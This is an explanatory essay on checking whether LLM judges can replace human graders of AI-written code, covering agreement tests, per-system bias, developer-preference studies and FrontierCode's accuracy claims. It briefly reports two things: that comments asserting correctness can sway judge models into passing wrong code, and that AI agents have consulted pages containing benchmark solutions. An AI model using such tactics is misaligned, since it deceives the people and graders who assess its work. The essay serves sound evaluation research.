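Researchers who want to replace a human grader entirely have a different question: is the judge at least as good as one more person? Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a statistical test for this. It needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items, and it works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator, A.
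2. For each item, check whether the judge or A agrees better with the remaining annotators. A tie counts in favour of both.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as A, and the share on which A did at least as well as the judge.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than A's share minus an allowance. The allowance reflects the greater cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues used 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
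5. Repeat for every other annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose that on 100 patches, the judge agrees better with the others on 10, A agrees better on 15, and they tie on 75. The judge did at least as well as A on 85 patches, and A did at least as well as the judge on 90, so their proportions differ by 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. If A is an expert, the allowance is 0.2, and the judge wins because the difference is three standard errors below it. If A is a crowd worker, the allowance is 0.1, and the judge does not win because the difference is only one standard error below it.

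A judge can pass the test with a generous allowance and still be clearly biased. Suppose three experts agree on all 100 patches, and the judge agrees with them except on 12 bad patches that it accepts. The judge passes with the expert allowance, but its acceptance rate is 12 percentage points too high, so the overall result still needs to be corrected.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. But success varied within datasets. In one set of skin lesion images, the models tested all passed on features related to colour but struggled with features related to shape, such as asymmetry.

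The test needs much more human overlap than most grading studies have. Three reviewers for each of 100 patches means 300 reviews, compared with 100 in the prediction-powered example. It also needs to know who gave each label. According to Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, the same people must label every item, and 11 of the 20 datasets they studied didn't meet the requirements. (The formulas do tolerate some gaps. In one dataset that Calderon and colleagues used, each item had labels from only about two of three experts.)

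Omar and colleagues' own version lets different people label different items, but each item still needs at least three labels. It repeatedly draws a random set of items, each with three human labels, replaces one label per item with the judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the judge may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If people reach an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so the data must show that alpha with the judge stays above 0.56.

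In Omar and colleagues' experiments with 18 judge models, the judge passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). This rose to 47% when each model used whichever of five prompting techniques worked best for it, though some of the rise may come from picking the best of five results. They also recommend using the test only if human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that the human graders share little judgement for the judge to preserve.

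Neither test, applied to all the items together, checks whether the judge treats every AI system alike.

### Mistakes that differ between systems

A judge can agree with people 90% of the time and still rank two systems in the wrong order:

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Patches that people accept | 50% | 44% |
| Good patches that the judge rejects | 10% | 0% |
| Bad patches that the judge accepts | 0% | 10% |
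| Patches that the judge accepts | 40% | 54% |
| Agreement between judge and people | 90% | 90% |

Human graders accept a larger share of X's patches than of Y's, by 6 percentage points, while the automated judge accepts a larger share of Y's, by 14 points. Correcting the judge's overall acceptance rate wouldn't help, because it already matches the human rate of 47% across the two systems combined. The study has to correct each system's rate separately, which takes many human grades. With 1,000 automated verdicts and 100 human grades per system, the corrected difference of 6 points has a standard error of 4.8 points. With 400 human grades per system, the standard error would still be 3.1 points.

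Li and colleagues' data contain a mild case of this. A reviewer graded the diagnoses of three models, both from the ordinary video consultations and from ones in which the models also received possible causes from the medical literature. The reviewer didn't know which was which. The table shows the percentage of diagnoses graded accurate:

| Model | Video: reviewer | Video: judge | With literature: reviewer | With literature: judge |
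|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 46.5 | 46.5 | 53.5 | 49.3 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 26.8 | 22.5 | 47.9 | 43.7 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 31.0 | 25.4 | 45.1 | 40.8 |

In the video consultations, the judge's rate equaled the reviewer's for GPT-5.6-luna but was 4.3 and 5.6 percentage points lower for the other two models. These gaps are only three and four diagnoses out of 71, so they could be chance, and they didn't change the models' ranking. But the 91.5% agreement came from GPT-5.6-luna's video consultations, the one case where the two rates were equal, so that check alone would have given no reason to correct any model's rate.

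The judge's error also changed within one model. The literature raised GPT-5.6-luna's accuracy by 7.0 points in the reviewer's grades, but by only 2.8 in the judge's. A study testing an improvement should therefore have people grade the work from both before and after it.

Differences in style are an obvious source of such errors. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) changed the appearance of code in five programming languages without changing what it did. Longer variable names and comments asserting that the code was correct typically made judge models more favourable, and some incorrect code passed after such a change. An AI system that habitually writes confident comments would benefit on every patch. So would a system whose style resembles the judge's own, which may be a problem with GDPval's automated grader.

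### How well judges predict developers' choices

Judge models match people more closely on some code-rating tasks than on others. Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, compared six models with earlier human ratings on ten tasks. One task was to rate whether a variable's name fits its value, so that a variable called "name" containing the number 2.5 should score badly. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.52 between two people and 0.49 between a person and a model, so on this narrow question the models were nearly interchangeable with a human rater.

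Ahmed and colleagues also found that models tended to agree with people on tasks where the models agreed with each other. Measuring agreement between models costs almost nothing, so researchers can use it to identify unsuitable tasks before hiring anyone. High agreement doesn't show that a task is suitable, because the models may share a bias.

Judges do much worse at predicting which code a developer will prefer. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges on choices that developers had made between two AI suggestions during their own work. They used about 500 choices from each of three settings: completing code as the developer types, editing code on request, and answering questions in a chat. For 30 choices in each setting, they also compared the developer's choice with the majority view of human annotators.

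| Setting | Best judge | Human annotators (95% interval) | Published gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 60.8% | 83.3% (66–93%) | 22.5 points |
| Editing | 47.0% | 66.7% (49–81%) | 15.9 points |
| Chat | 57.6% | 70.0% (52–83%) | 12.4 points |

The best judges were therefore 12 to 23 points below the human level. For editing, the published percentages give a gap of 19.7 points, not 15.9. The human figures are very uncertain because they come from so few examples, and for chat the interval includes the best judge's result. They also describe a majority, which usually predicts better than one person, so a single annotator might score below the majority too.

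The scoring method probably also widens the gap. The researchers showed each pair to the judge twice, reversing the order the second time. The accuracy figures evidently count a judge as wrong if its answer changed with the order, because several judges scored below 35% on editing, where guessing once would give 50%. A judge that saw each pair only once, in random order, would be right on about half of the pairs where the order changes its answer. This would raise the best chat result to about 64% and shrink the gap there from 12 points to 6. For completion, the gap would still be about 18 points.

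Mittal and colleagues also found that, in chat, the judges gave more weight than developers did to explanations of the code, and less to whether the answer suited the developer's particular problem. For code completions and edits, the judges gave too little weight to clarity. These preferences are systematic, so they won't average out over more comparisons, and they give an advantage to any AI system that writes long explanations. The general-purpose judges in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may predict developers' choices better, but that needs checking against new human choices.

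### FrontierCode and the claim of 81%

More than 20 maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the criteria for FrontierCode's 150 tasks, and a judge model applies them to patches instead of using its own criteria. Other checks don't depend on how the judge model rates a patch. For example, the benchmark runs AI-written tests on the original, faulty code to check that they fail, because tests that pass there don't detect the problem.

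Language models still affect the result in two main ways, and a mistake in either can change the verdict. A judge model scores the patch against the maintainers' written criteria for code quality. On complex tasks, a model also adapts the hidden tests to fit the patch, so that a correct solution doesn't fail just because it names a function differently.

In June 2026, Lu and colleagues reported that FrontierCode had an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark. A false positive here is a wrong solution that the benchmark accepts. The same announcement also describes the 81% as a reduction in misclassification errors compared with "other leading benchmarks". The two claims differ because misclassifications also include correct solutions that the benchmark rejects, and SWE-Bench Pro is only one benchmark.

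The 81% reduction is relative to another benchmark's error rate and comes from an analysis of AI agents' attempts at the tasks. Lu and colleagues compare the underlying rates in a chart but don't state them in the text. A reduction of that size could take the rate from 50% to 9.5%, or from 5% to about 1%. They also don't explain who decided which solutions were really wrong, or whether those people knew the benchmark's verdict.

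There is no published figure for agreement between maintainers. Each task's author revised it together with an experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher, which improves a rubric but doesn't show whether another maintainer would have written the same one. According to the announcement, maintainers would approve any patch that satisfies the criteria. That prediction is plausible after more than 40 hours of work per task, but the announcement includes no maintainers' verdicts to test it against.

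In a small study, two maintainers from each of ten projects could independently review the same ten AI patches from their project, without knowing which five had passed the benchmark. The 200 reviews would show how often maintainers reject patches that passed, accept patches that failed, and disagree with each other.

The benchmark has since changed, so even a good calibration from June would need repeating. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a revision that gives zero to attempts in which the AI system consulted web pages containing the solution. Version 2.0, released in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Cognition reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0, while Gemini 4 Argon fell from 47.5% to 26.3%, widening the gap from 7 points to 19. Harder tasks may have revealed a real difference between the models, or the new criteria may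 penalise habits that maintainers would tolerate. Having maintainers grade both models' patches blind could show which explanation is right, which the benchmark's scores can't do.
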